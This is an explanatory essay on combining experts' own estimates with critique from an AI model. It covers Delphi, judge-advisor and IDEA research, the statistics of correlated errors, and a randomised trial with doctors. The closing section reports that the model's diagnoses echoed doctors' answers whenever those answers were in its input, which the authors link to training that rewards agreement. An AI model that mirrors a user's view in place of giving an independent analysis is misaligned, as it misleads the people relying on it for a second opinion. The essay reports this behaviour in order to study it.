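# Combining human analysis with criticism from an AI model in expert judgement

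## The four stages and how they fit together

Expert judgement is the use of informed people's estimates where data are missing or would come too late to guide a decision. Governments, hospitals and companies depend on it for forecasts, diagnoses and estimates of risk. An expert can now ask an AI model to criticise a draft judgement before settling on an answer. One way of organising this has four stages. First, the expert answers alone. Second, an AI model criticises the answer. Third, the expert writes down which points to accept, which to reject and why. Fourth, the expert hands in a result, which a coordinator combines with the results of other people who worked independently.

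Most of this procedure has precedents older than language models, but no published study seems to test all four stages together. Anyone judging whether the whole procedure works therefore has to combine evidence from studies of its parts.

### What happens at each stage

In a hypothetical example, five analysts at an investment fund must each estimate the probability that a drug regulator will approve a certain drug before the end of the year.

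Each analyst first writes an *unaided estimate*, which is their answer, with reasons, before they see anything from the model. It includes a probability and a range around it. It also includes a base rate, meaning how often events of this kind happen (here, the share of similar applications that the regulator approved on time), the main reasons for going above or below that rate, and a line on what would change the analyst's mind. The analyst files all this and cannot edit it afterwards. This records what the analyst knows before the model can influence it, and it is the only fixed record against which anyone can later measure what the model changed. The line on what would change the analyst's mind is easy to skip but probably worth keeping. An analyst who wrote "a second failed trial" in advance should find it harder to dismiss that point when it appears in the model's output.

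The model has two tasks, which should be kept in separate sessions. In one session, the coordinator gives the model the question and any background documents, but nothing that an analyst wrote, and records the model's probability. This is called the *blind model answer* because the analyst's estimate cannot influence it. In the other session, the analyst pastes in the unaided estimate and asks for a *model challenge*, a criticism of the estimate and the reasoning behind it, meant to bring up what the analyst overlooked. Specific requests are more useful than general ones. For example, the analyst can ask whether the base rate comes from the right group of cases, what evidence points the other way, whether the question could mean something else, and where to check each factual claim. Analysts may see the criticism alone or together with the blind model answer, but seeing the answer can move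 them towards its number without their having weighed any of the arguments.

The analyst next writes a *reason record*, which notes whether they accepted or rejected each point in the model's output, and why. Suppose one analyst put the chance of approval at 70%, and the model's output objects that the regulator has missed several recent deadlines and that an outside panel voted against a similar drug. The analyst might accept the point about deadlines after checking the dates, and reject the point about the panel because the other drug had a safety problem that this one lacks. Two lines are enough for this record. Writing it makes the analyst judge each objection on its merits and gives colleagues something to check once the outcome is known. The analyst then gives a *revised estimate*, again with a range, which may be the same as the unaided one.

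In *aggregation*, the coordinator combines several people's revised estimates into one using a fixed rule, such as the mean, the median or a vote. The coordinator also receives each person's unaided estimate and reason record, and so can work out what the group would have answered without the model. The coordinator must choose the rule before seeing any estimates, and the analysts must not see one another's estimates. Aggregation is meant to let errors in opposite directions cancel, which they do less well if one model has pushed everybody's estimates in the same direction.

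The stages up to the revised estimate are a form of *AI as advisor*, in which a model recommends and a person makes the final decision. Aggregation then produces a group answer that no one person decides.

### Delphi, judges and advisors, and IDEA

The oldest precursor is the Delphi method, a way of questioning experts in rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised it in the early 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, reported an experiment from about ten years earlier. Seven experts answered five questionnaires, roughly a week apart, on how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. Brown (1968) recounts in *Delphi Process* that the largest answer was about 100 times the smallest at the start and about 3 times the smallest at the end.

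*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists the method's basic features: opinions circulate anonymously, feedback comes in controlled rounds, and a statistic represents the group's answer. The designers wanted people to exchange reasons as they would in a committee, but without one person dominating or anyone refusing to back down from what they had said in public.

Brown's example is a forecast of the world's population in 2000. Panel members first give an estimate. In the next questionnaire, they see the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, reconsider their estimates, and explain their answers. They then read a summary of the reasons for high and low figures and must say which arguments they find unconvincing, and why. In the last round, they read the counter-arguments and can revise their estimates once more. The median of the final answers becomes the panel's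 forecast.

Saying which arguments fail to convince, and why, is an early form of the reason record. The big difference is that a Delphi panellist reads objections from colleagues who may know quite different things, while five analysts who consult one model all read objections from the same source. One advantage of the model is that it challenges everyone, wherever their answer falls. In the version of Delphi that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) describes in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, the organisers invite people outside the middle half of the answers to defend or re-evaluate theirs, so somebody near the median with poor reasons faces little scrutiny.

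Psychologists studied a smaller unit, one person and one adviser. In their standard design, the judge-advisor system, a "judge" answers a question, receives an adviser's answer and then answers again, and researchers measure how far the judge's answer moved. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) credits the design to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). Researchers who study AI advice use almost the same design. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. In 20 of them, people committed to an answer before they saw the model's.

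The closest existing method is the IDEA protocol for expert elicitation (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) ran it by email with 76 participants in eight groups. They asked 14 questions about future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of crown-of-thorns starfish that divers would count at one reef. Each participant privately gave a low figure, a high figure, a best guess and a level of confidence. The facilitator sent every group an anonymous chart of its answers with participants' comments, circulated the discussion for ten days, and then collected a second private estimate from each participant. The arithmetic mean served as the group's answer, so participants did not have to agree. The protocol also works for probabilities. In *Predicting and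 reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate of the chance that a social-science claim would replicate.

The reef study would nearly match the four-stage procedure if a model challenge replaced its ten days of discussion and a reason record were added, so it is a useful guide to what criticism can do. One participant first estimated 60 starfish per survey tow, wrote during the discussion that this was a mistake, and revised the estimate to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Very large improvements on that question usually came from clearing up how someone had read the wording, a modest task that a model can plausibly do.

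Most participants were far more reluctant to revise their answers. The 58 people who stayed to the end changed their best guess on a median of three of the 13 questions that Hemming and colleagues could score. Those who changed a best guess improved it in a median of 67% of cases, but the group means improved in only 52%. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come simply from asking people to think again.

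### The five analysts in numbers

Now give the invented analysts some figures. The blind model answer is 40%, and every analyst sees it along with the criticism.

| Analyst | Unaided estimate | Revised estimate | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 35% | 0.5 |
| B | 40% | 40% | undefined |
| C | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| D | 60% | 50% | 0.5 |
| E | 70% | 55% | 0.5 |
| Mean | 49% | 45% | |

The *weight of advice* is how far a person moved towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, writes it as

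weight of advice = |final − initial| / |advice − initial|

For analyst E, the weight is |55 − 70| / |40 − 70| = 15/30 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person kept their first estimate, and a weight of 1 means that they fully adopted the advice. The formula makes sense only when the final estimate lies between the first one and the advice, as it did in over 95% of Yaniv's cases. It can't be used for analyst B, who already agreed with the model, because the denominator is then zero.

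E is open-minded compared with participants in laboratory studies. Yaniv had 30 students estimate the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, then showed them another student's estimate and let them revise their own, with a small payment for accuracy. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. Yaniv's explanation is that people have access to the reasons for their own opinion but not to the adviser's reasons. A model's challenge supplies those missing reasons, so it should raise the weight of advice. A separate and more important question is whether it raises the weight of good advice more than that of bad advice.

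The model's figure may have influenced Analyst C even though C's weight is 0. In six experiments, Schultze and colleagues found that people were much more likely to keep their first estimate when the advice was close to it, and that close advice also raised their confidence most. C could keep the same 45% estimate but give a narrower range, having learned only that the model's figure was similar. The revised estimate therefore needs its own range.

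*Anchoring* is the influence of an earlier number or answer on a later judgement. E's 55% may have been influenced by two anchors, E's own 70% and the model's 40%. Answering first keeps the model's number out of the unaided estimate, but people then stick to what they wrote. Participants in the reef study appeared to anchor strongly on their first estimates. The weight of advice cannot separate anchoring from persuasion either. E may have moved 15 points because the missed deadlines were a good argument or because 40% was on the screen. Only the reason record might show which, and even then E could have moved first and found the reason afterwards.

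*Over-reliance* is following a model's wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting its correct advice. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. On a question with a definite answer, such as a diagnosis, researchers can measure all three if they have the person's first answer. Without it, they can't tell whether a doctor who names the same disease as the model followed the model or already thought so. The informative cases are those where the person's first answer differs from the model's. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures based on these cases: how often people switch when they were wrong and the model was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the model was wrong. Someone who always switches gets a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second.

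A forecast of 40% fits this scheme less neatly, because a single outcome does not make it right or wrong. Forecasters use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

If the regulator does not approve the drug, the mean of the unaided estimates scores 0.49², or 0.240, and the mean of the revised estimates scores 0.45², or 0.203, so the revision helped. If the regulator does approve it, the scores are 0.51² = 0.260 before and 0.55² = 0.303 after, so the revision hurt. One decision therefore cannot show whether consulting the model was wise. The revised mean was the better forecast if the true chance of approval was below 47%, the midpoint between the two means, and the worse forecast if it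 was above. Only scores over many questions can show whether revisions tend to help or hurt. The model's effect on the group's answer also depends on the aggregation rule. If the coordinator had chosen the median in advance, that answer would have been 45% both before and after the revisions.

The spread, however, shrank whatever the regulator did. The unaided estimates ran from 30% to 70% and the revised ones from 35% to 55%, so the range halved from 40 points to 20 whether the revision helped or hurt. Closer agreement therefore gives a coordinator no evidence of accuracy.

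Researchers at RAND encountered this in 1964. In a test that Brown describes, staff members answered almanac questions with known numerical answers. One group completed four questionnaires with feedback from other members, and a control group answered twice without feedback. Feedback produced a sharper consensus, but at the second round the group with feedback was no more accurate than the control group. Brown also reports that in graduate seminars on business forecasting, students who used Delphi predicted 16 economic series more accurately than students who conferred freely. But open discussion is easier to outperform than people reconsidering their answers on their own. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique published by RAND, called conventional Delphi "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique".

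### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show when a model's challenge must improve the group's answer and when it must damage it, given assumptions about how judges' errors relate and how well people tell good advice from bad. It cannot supply the values of those two factors for real analysts and models.

Experiments can show cause and effect because the researcher randomly assigns who gets a challenge from a model or has to write reasons, but their weakness is realism. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers and 7 used a simulated AI system. Most of the tasks also had fixed answers that participants could simply accept or reject. A professional forecaster works in very different conditions, on a question that nobody can yet answer and with a model that produces paragraphs of argument. The direction of an effect may carry over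 to that setting, but its size is much less likely to.

Organisational records, such as a company's log of when staff overrode a model, come from professionals with something at stake. But those overrides were not assigned at random. People tend to override a model when a case looks odd to them, so a poor record on overrides might reflect hard cases as much as bad judgement.

A reanalysis takes people's existing estimates and combines them in new ways. This makes it easy to compare many aggregation rules on the same data. Because the estimates are fixed, a reanalysis cannot show how those people would have answered after a model challenged them.

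Forecasting tournaments come closest to actual use, with unresolved questions, real outcomes and Brier scores over many forecasts. Entrants mostly choose their own methods, so it is rarely clear which part of a method produced a good score. The date of a tournament also matters more than the date of a psychology experiment. Yaniv's experiments with students are probably still a fair guide to how people treat advice, but a comparison between people and a model from before 2025 is a poor guide to how good a model's advice is now.

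## Theory: the value of independence and of telling good advice from bad

When several experts consult the same AI model, each may become more accurate, but their errors also become more alike. Averaging cancels errors that differ, so the group's average can become less accurate even if every member improves. A short formula shows when this happens to numerical estimates. For choices between two options, such as whether a mole is benign or malignant, signal detection theory shows how much accuracy depends on people's ability to tell the model's good advice from its bad advice.

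### The variance of an average

Suppose n people estimate the same quantity. Over many questions their errors average zero, each person's error has variance s² (the average squared error), and any two people's errors have correlation r. The error of the group's mean is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of that sum contains n individual variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by n² gives

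variance of the mean = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If n people's errors each have variance s² and every pair of errors has correlation r, the error of their average has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With independent errors (r = 0) this is s²/n, and with identical errors (r = 1) it is s², so the extra people add nothing. For five people with s² = 1 and r = 0.2, it is 1.8/5 = 0.36.

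Now suppose all five consult the same model. Each person's variance falls to 0.6, but r rises to 0.6 because they have all adopted some of the same mistakes. The variance of the mean becomes 0.6 × 3.4/5 = 0.408. The group's squared error has risen by 13%, even though each person's has fallen by 40%.

Each person's variance has a shared part, rs², and a private part, (1 − r)s². Averaging across n people divides the private part by n but leaves the shared part unchanged.

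| | Shared part | Private part | One person | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36 |
| After the model | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.36 + 0.048 = 0.408 |

The model removed 0.56 of private error and added 0.16 of shared error. This reduces total error for one person but increases it for a group of five, because averaging would have removed most of the private error anyway. With the same figures, error still falls for a group of three (from 0.467 to 0.44) but rises for a group of four (from 0.40 to 0.42).

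The same reasoning applies to probability forecasts. The expected Brier score is the squared error from the event's true probability, plus a term for luck that no method can reduce. If a typical analyst is off by 20 percentage points, the model improves each analyst's expected score by 0.016 and worsens the group's by about 0.002, a loss that would be very hard to detect in practice.

The figures in the example are plausible. They are almost exactly what would result if everyone moved 45% of the way towards a model that is as accurate as each of them and whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with theirs. Such a model is as good as a sixth colleague, and if the coordinator had counted its answer once, as a sixth estimate, the variance would have fallen to 0.333.

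With such a model, each person does best with a weight of advice of 0.5, but the group does best if everyone uses one-sixth, and it does worse than with no advice if everyone goes above one-third. The average weight of 0.27 among Yaniv's students looks stubborn for individuals but would have been fairly sensible in this group.

If the model's expected squared error is below that of the group's mean, moving everyone the same fraction of the way towards the model's answer cannot increase the expected squared error of the group's mean. A coordinator should therefore compare the model's error with that of the group's mean (0.36 here) rather than with a typical analyst's.

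### How independent are the errors in practice?

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. Under the assumptions above, that number is n/[1 + (n − 1)r]. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this measure to Kish's work on survey sampling in 1965. The five analysts are worth 2.8 independent people before they consult the model and 1.5 afterwards. Adding more analysts cannot raise the number above 1/r, which is 5 when r is 0.2 and 1.7 when r is 0.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for panels of language models that act as judges.

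Errors that offset one another are even better than independent errors. With r = −0.1, the variance for five people is 0.12, the same as for more than eight independent people. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) concludes that the best person to add to a group is the one who differs most from the others, even if that person is sometimes less skilled.

Giving each analyst a different model probably restores less independence than it seems to. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, which would make five such models worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but that range comes from earlier work rather than from the same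 questions. The 0.77 also overstates how alike the models' reasoning is, because two forecasters who always gave the true probability would have identical errors even if they reasoned differently.

Other studies have found similar results. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading models made highly correlated predictions on Metaculus questions, although Grok 4 differed more from the rest and so added more to a combination. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more correlated errors. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites Jeddi and colleagues, who found that more accurate models make forecasts that more closely resemble the average human forecast. Better models may therefore add less new information to a group.

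None of this shows that people absorb a model's errors when they consult it. Spiro looked for signs of this on 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The site's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but a general drift towards the true outcomes could explain the movement. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, so it is weak evidence against an influence.

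### A bias that everyone shares

The formula assumes that errors average zero. If every estimate is 5 points too high, the mean is also 5 points too high, however many people contribute. The expected squared error of the mean is its variance plus the square of its bias, and adding people reduces only the variance. If the model halves the group's variance from 0.36 to 0.18 but gives everybody a bias of 0.5, the expected squared error rises from 0.36 to 0.18 + 0.25 = 0.43.

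Biases in opposite directions cancel, so a mix of optimists and pessimists does little harm. Bias from a shared source is more dangerous because it does not cancel. If only one of five analysts knows a fact, it enters the mean with a weight of one-fifth, but a misleading argument that all five read on the screen enters with full weight. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) makes the more general point that the bias caused by any information judges share does not shrink as the group grows.

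A coordinator can subtract a bias of known size, and *Partial Information Framework* (2015) suggests doing this before combining forecasts. Spiro's three models all gave too much probability to "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. To find such a pattern, the coordinator needs a record of blind model answers to questions with known outcomes, and that record may not apply to a new model or a new kind of question.

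Davis-Stober and colleagues found that the weighted average of a group's judgements almost always outperforms a single member, even when the group shares a bias, because averaging still removes members' individual errors. If a group that consulted a model does better than its typical member, this is therefore no evidence that consulting the model helped.

### When nobody knows how good the model is

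Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied an expert who knows how often the model agrees with them but not how often it is right. This is common, because an expert can quickly get more forecasts from a model but must wait to learn the outcomes. They asked when such an expert can be sure of gaining from the model's answer at every level of model accuracy the expert considers possible.

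If the model's errors tend to run opposite to the expert's, a cautious rule that always helps exists, provided the model's answers have at least some minimum relation to the truth. If the errors run in the same direction, there is a stricter condition:

largest plausible covariance of the two errors < smallest plausible covariance of the model's answer with the truth × share of the variation in the expert's estimates that is noise

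For an expert whose estimates are one-fifth noise, the shared error must be less than a fifth of the model's relation to the truth. The better the expert, the harder this condition is to meet. The standard is demanding because it requires a guarantee, but an expert who knew the model's track record could gain from any new information in its answers.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human errors and those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On predictions of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments, the correlation was 0.22, and it fell to −0.34 when they prompted for contrarian reasoning. The contrarian predictions were less accurate on their own but more useful when combined with the human ones. The combined prediction had a squared error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0051 with ordinary prompting and 0.0052 for the best use of the human predictions alone. Of the 12 combinations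 of prompt and task, this was the only one with a negative correlation.

On ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, the same approach cut the correlation from 0.96 to 0.50 but hardly improved the combined forecast. The human forecasts there had an average squared error of 0.51, about twice that of answering 50% every time, so those data look odd. The survey experiments are better evidence that asking a model to disagree can make it more useful, though the gain was small there too.

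### Accepting and rejecting advice as signal detection

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to people who disagree with a model and must decide whether to switch to its answer. The *hit rate* (HR) is how often they switch when the model is right, and the *false alarm rate* (FAR) is how often they switch when it is wrong.

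Discrimination, written d′, and response bias, written c, come from these two rates:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. People who switch equally often whether the model is right or wrong have a d′ of zero. A positive c means a person leans towards keeping their own answer, and a negative c means they lean towards the model's.

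Let h be the accuracy of a person working alone and m the accuracy of the model. Berger and colleagues assume that the two err independently and that nobody changes an answer that the model agrees with. With AI as advisor,

accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)(1 − FAR) + (1 − h)m × HR

The three terms cover cases where both are right, where the person is right and keeps that answer, and where the person is wrong and switches.

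The *hybrid confirmation tree* is a rule under which a person and a model answer separately and a second person decides if they disagree. The second person does not see the model's answer. If everyone's errors are independent,

accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh

AI as advisor and the tree differ only in who settles a disagreement. With AI as advisor, the first person settles it by judging the model's advice. In the tree, a second person of accuracy h judges the case afresh.

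In this example, h = 0.75 and m = 0.80. The last three columns show the percentage of cases in which each arrangement ends with the right answer.

| First person and model | Share of cases | AI as advisor | Tree, independent errors | Tree, observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Person right, model wrong | 15% | 80% | 75% | 47% |
| Person wrong, model right | 20% | 34% | 75% | 71% |
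| Both wrong | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall accuracy | | 78.8% | 86.25% | 81.25% |

The advisor column uses rates that Berger and colleagues estimated from ten existing datasets, in which people adopted 34% of correct opposing advice and 20% of wrong opposing advice. At those rates, a person with a model reaches 78.8%, better than the person alone but worse than the model alone.

If errors are independent, the tree does much better than either. But in the same datasets, when the model was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, rather than the 75% that independence would imply, presumably because cases that mislead a model are often hard for people too. When the model was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time. Using these rates instead of the independent ones lowers the tree's accuracy to about 81%, which removes most of its advantage over the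 model.

Even that remaining advantage depends on the accuracies chosen. Across the ten datasets, the model was right in 77% of cases. It disagreed with the first person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. With those shares, the same calculation gives about 77% accuracy for the tree, the same as the model alone, and about 74% for AI as advisor.

Berger and colleagues argue that AI is weak as an advisor because people are poor at telling good advice from bad and because they take too little advice. The average rates suggest that taking too little matters more. For people receiving advice, d′ is 0.43 and c is 0.63. The same calculation for the second person's decisions in the tree gives a d′ of 0.48 and a c of −0.31. The second person is barely better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but sides with the model far more often. If people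 receiving advice were as inclined to side with the model, their accuracy would also be about 81%, even with no improvement in discrimination. This comparison is rough because the rates are averages over ten datasets that differ widely.

### When each arrangement wins

With AI as advisor, people who cannot tell right advice from wrong have accuracy h if they never switch to the model's answer, m if they always switch, and something in between if they switch at random. To do better than both the person alone and the model alone, people must adopt right advice more often than wrong advice.

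AI as advisor can outperform the tree when people discriminate well between good and bad advice. In the example, a d′ of 1.35 with no lean either way gives 86.25%, the same as the tree with independent errors. Matching the tree at its observed rates would require a d′ of only 0.54. People in the ten datasets were not far below that, but they leaned too heavily towards their own answers. When people discriminate poorly and lean this way, the tree does better, as long as the second person is reasonably accurate.

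A much stronger model is best left alone, if accuracy is all that matters. With independent errors, the tree improves on the model only if

m/(1 − m) < [h/(1 − h)]²

When people are 75% accurate, second opinions overturn more right answers than wrong ones if the model's accuracy is above 90%. At the observed rates, this limit falls to about 83%. Above the limit, AI as advisor does better the more readily people accept the advice. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) gives an example from forecasts of how business ventures would rank. The best human's ranking combined with that of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated less with the results than the model's ranking alone.

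If the person is much more accurate than the model, advice can make the person's judgements worse. With h = 0.90, m = 0.60 and the same switching rates of 34% and 20%, using AI as an advisor gives about 85% accuracy, compared with 90% for the person alone. The tree gives about 92% if errors are independent. People receiving advice could match that only if they rejected nearly all of it but still recognised the rare cases in which the model was right and they were wrong. A majority vote among three such people would reach 97%, so money would be better spent on more experts.

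In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) let errors depend on one another. The tree does best when people and the model have similar accuracy and people's answers resemble one another's more than they resemble the model's. If people's answers closely resemble both one another's and the model's, the tree cannot outperform both the model and a three-person majority vote. In all six datasets they tested, two of them on geopolitical forecasting, the tree was more accurate than the vote but less accurate than the model alone.

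These accuracy formulas apply only loosely to forecasting. To use the tree, the companion paper turned forecasts above 50% into "yes" and those below into "no", which treats 55% and 95% as the same answer. Forecasters can also move part of the way towards a model's forecast, so the nearest equivalent of discrimination is a higher weight of advice on questions where the model turns out to be closer to the outcome than the forecaster was. Measuring this takes many questions, as does comparing Brier scores.

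### What each stage has to change

In the example with h = 0.75 and m = 0.80, each percentage point added to the hit rate raises overall accuracy by 0.20 points, and each point added to the false alarm rate lowers it by 0.15. These figures can be used to estimate how much some parts of the four-stage procedure affect accuracy.

Making an unaided estimate first takes time, and people who have committed to an answer may reject good advice. For one person, answering first is worthwhile only if it lowers the false alarm rate by more than 1.33 points for each point it lowers the hit rate. In a group, it can also help by keeping people's errors different. If the model cuts each person's variance to 0.6, a group of five still benefits from the model as long as the correlation between their errors (r) stays below 0.5. Unaided estimates are also needed to calculate a hit rate, even if they change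 no answers.

To help a group of n analysts, the model's challenge must remove more than n units of private error for each unit of shared error it adds. With five analysts, removing 0.56 of private error would justify adding at most 0.112 of shared error, but the example added 0.16. Finding a mistake in one analyst's arithmetic removes private error and adds almost no shared error. Showing all five the number 40% is riskier, because any error in it could affect all their estimates. In theory, then, analysts should see the model's criticism but not its blind answer, unless the model is known to be more accurate than the group's mean.

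A reason record has to make people better at choosing which points to accept. If it raised the hit rate from 34% to 44% without changing the false alarm rate, it would add two right answers per 100 cases and bring AI as advisor just above the model alone. Even if people wrote records only in the 35 cases per 100 where they disagree with the model, each extra right answer would take about 18 records. If writing reasons made people defend their first answers, and both rates fell by 10 points, accuracy would drop by half a point. If both rates rose by 10 points, accuracy would rise by half a point without any improvement in judgement, so a study that reports only accuracy cannot show that people have learned to choose better.

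The value of aggregation depends on how much private error is left to cancel. Going from one analyst to five cuts the variance by 0.64 in the group that did not consult the model and by 0.19 in the group that did. Adding a sixth cuts it by a further 0.027 in the first group and 0.008 in the second, so an additional expert reduces the variance less than a third as much when everyone has consulted the model.

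In the worked example, the tree needs a second person in 35 of every 100 cases, within the range of 20 to 49 that Berger and colleagues found. At the observed rates, those 35 extra judgements produce about 2.5 more right answers than AI as advisor, or one for every 14 judgements. An organisation that is free to use the model alone would gain much less per judgement from the tree, because it would need 135 human judgements to get 1.25 more right answers.

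## Experiments on who answers first, the person or the model

People who have already answered a question usually give advice too little weight. In judge-advisor experiments, they move about 30% of the way towards the advice on average, although moving halfway would generally be rational if the advice is honest and independent of their own estimate. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, take both figures from earlier research. Someone who answers before seeing the model's answer may therefore keep a wrong answer when the model offers a better one.

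People seem to discount advice less when it comes from software. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.45 for algorithmic advice in one study, and 0.54 among general practitioners who judged cancer risk with an AI system's help. Committing to an answer first does not always make people stick to it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played an online game in which they made forecasts for a city's services, received numerical advice and forecast again. When two AI systems advised them, they gave their first forecast about one-third of the weight, as a simple average of the three numbers would.

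Everybody in these experiments answered before seeing the model's answer, so they don't measure the effect of answering first. Measuring it requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to answer before or after seeing the model's answer.

### A trial with 70 doctors

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, ran such an experiment with 70 American doctors between December 2024 and January 2025. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two physicians marked each answer out of 19 without knowing where it came from.

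The AI system was a version of GPT-4 with instructions to analyse the case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and comment on each diagnosis. In the model-first group, 27 doctors could read the model's diagnoses before giving their own. In the model-second group, 43 doctors answered using ordinary sources such as PubMed and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. After reading its output, they had to keep or revise their answers.

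| | Doctors before using the model | Doctors, model second | Doctors, model first | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored answers | 146 | 146 | 108 | 30 |
| Mean score | 75% | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Mean time per case | | 688 seconds | 631 seconds | |

The trial had no separate group that worked without the model, so the 75% for "conventional resources" is the score of the model-second group's first answers. The rise from 75% to 82% (6.8 points, 95% CI 4.0 to 9.6) therefore compares the same people before and after they consulted the model, and some of it may come from looking at the case again. The difference between 75% and 85% (9.9 points, 95% CI 4.7 to 15) compares different people, so it is a fair comparison only if the two groups were equally good at the start.

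The paper also gives two scores for the model alone, 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The 90% is probably the median of 89.5% given in the discussion, rounded, and the 87% is probably the mean. The doctors' scores are means, so the 87% is the right comparison. The model-first group scored within 2 points of it and the model-second group within 5. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between doctors who used the model and the model alone, but with only 30 model answers, they could easily have missed one.

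The model-first group's total score was 3.0 points higher, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so this is weak evidence that order doesn't matter. The interval includes both a small advantage for answering before seeing the model's answer and a fairly large one for seeing the model's answer first.

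On the final diagnosis and next steps, which the paper calls clinically actionable decisions, the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16). These decisions are the part of the answer that would affect a patient, but they carry only 4 of the 19 marks, so the advantage adds about 1.9 points to the total score. On the other 15 marks, for listing diagnoses and weighing evidence, the groups differed by 0.4 points. The 8.9-point result needs some caution because it was one of several secondary comparisons and comes from a simple test on individual cases, although each doctor supplied about four of them.

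The doctors who answered first were willing to change their answers. After they consulted the model, their score on the actionable decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen of the 43 typed only what the procedure required into the system, and all 14 still changed something in their answers.

The way the doctors used the model may also have mattered. In an earlier trial with the same cases, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave doctors an ordinary chatbot and found no significant improvement, although the chatbot alone had a median score of 92%. Everett and colleagues credit their structured procedure for the difference. Experience may also explain it, since 32% of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new trial.

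### When the model reads the person's answer first

The system had instructions to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. But doctors in the model-second group pasted the case and their answers into the same conversation. The person running the sessions noticed that the model's analyses looked suspiciously like the doctors' own, so Everett and colleagues checked whether the model's were independent.

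The researchers took 58 cases from two of the six vignettes, half from the group where the model answered second and half from the group where it answered first. For the model-second cases, they counted how often the model's list of diagnoses included every diagnosis the doctor had written. For the model-first cases, where the model had read only the vignette, they compared its list with what doctors in the other group had written about the same patient. The model's list covered all the doctor's diagnoses in 14 of 29 cases (48%) when those diagnoses were in its input and in 1 of 29 (3%) when they were not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

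This is anchoring in reverse, with the person's answer influencing the model's. Everett and colleagues suggest that training is partly responsible, because people who rate a model's outputs tend to prefer agreement, and training on those ratings rewards it. A simpler reason is also that a language model's output depends on all the text in its input, so telling it to ignore a passage is less effective than leaving the passage out.

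The check was not planned in advance, used a small sample, and relied on GPT-4o to decide which diagnoses matched. The model could also list a doctor's diagnosis without endorsing it. Everett and colleagues scored the model's own answers only in the model-first group, so the trial cannot show whether reading the doctor's answers made the model less accurate.

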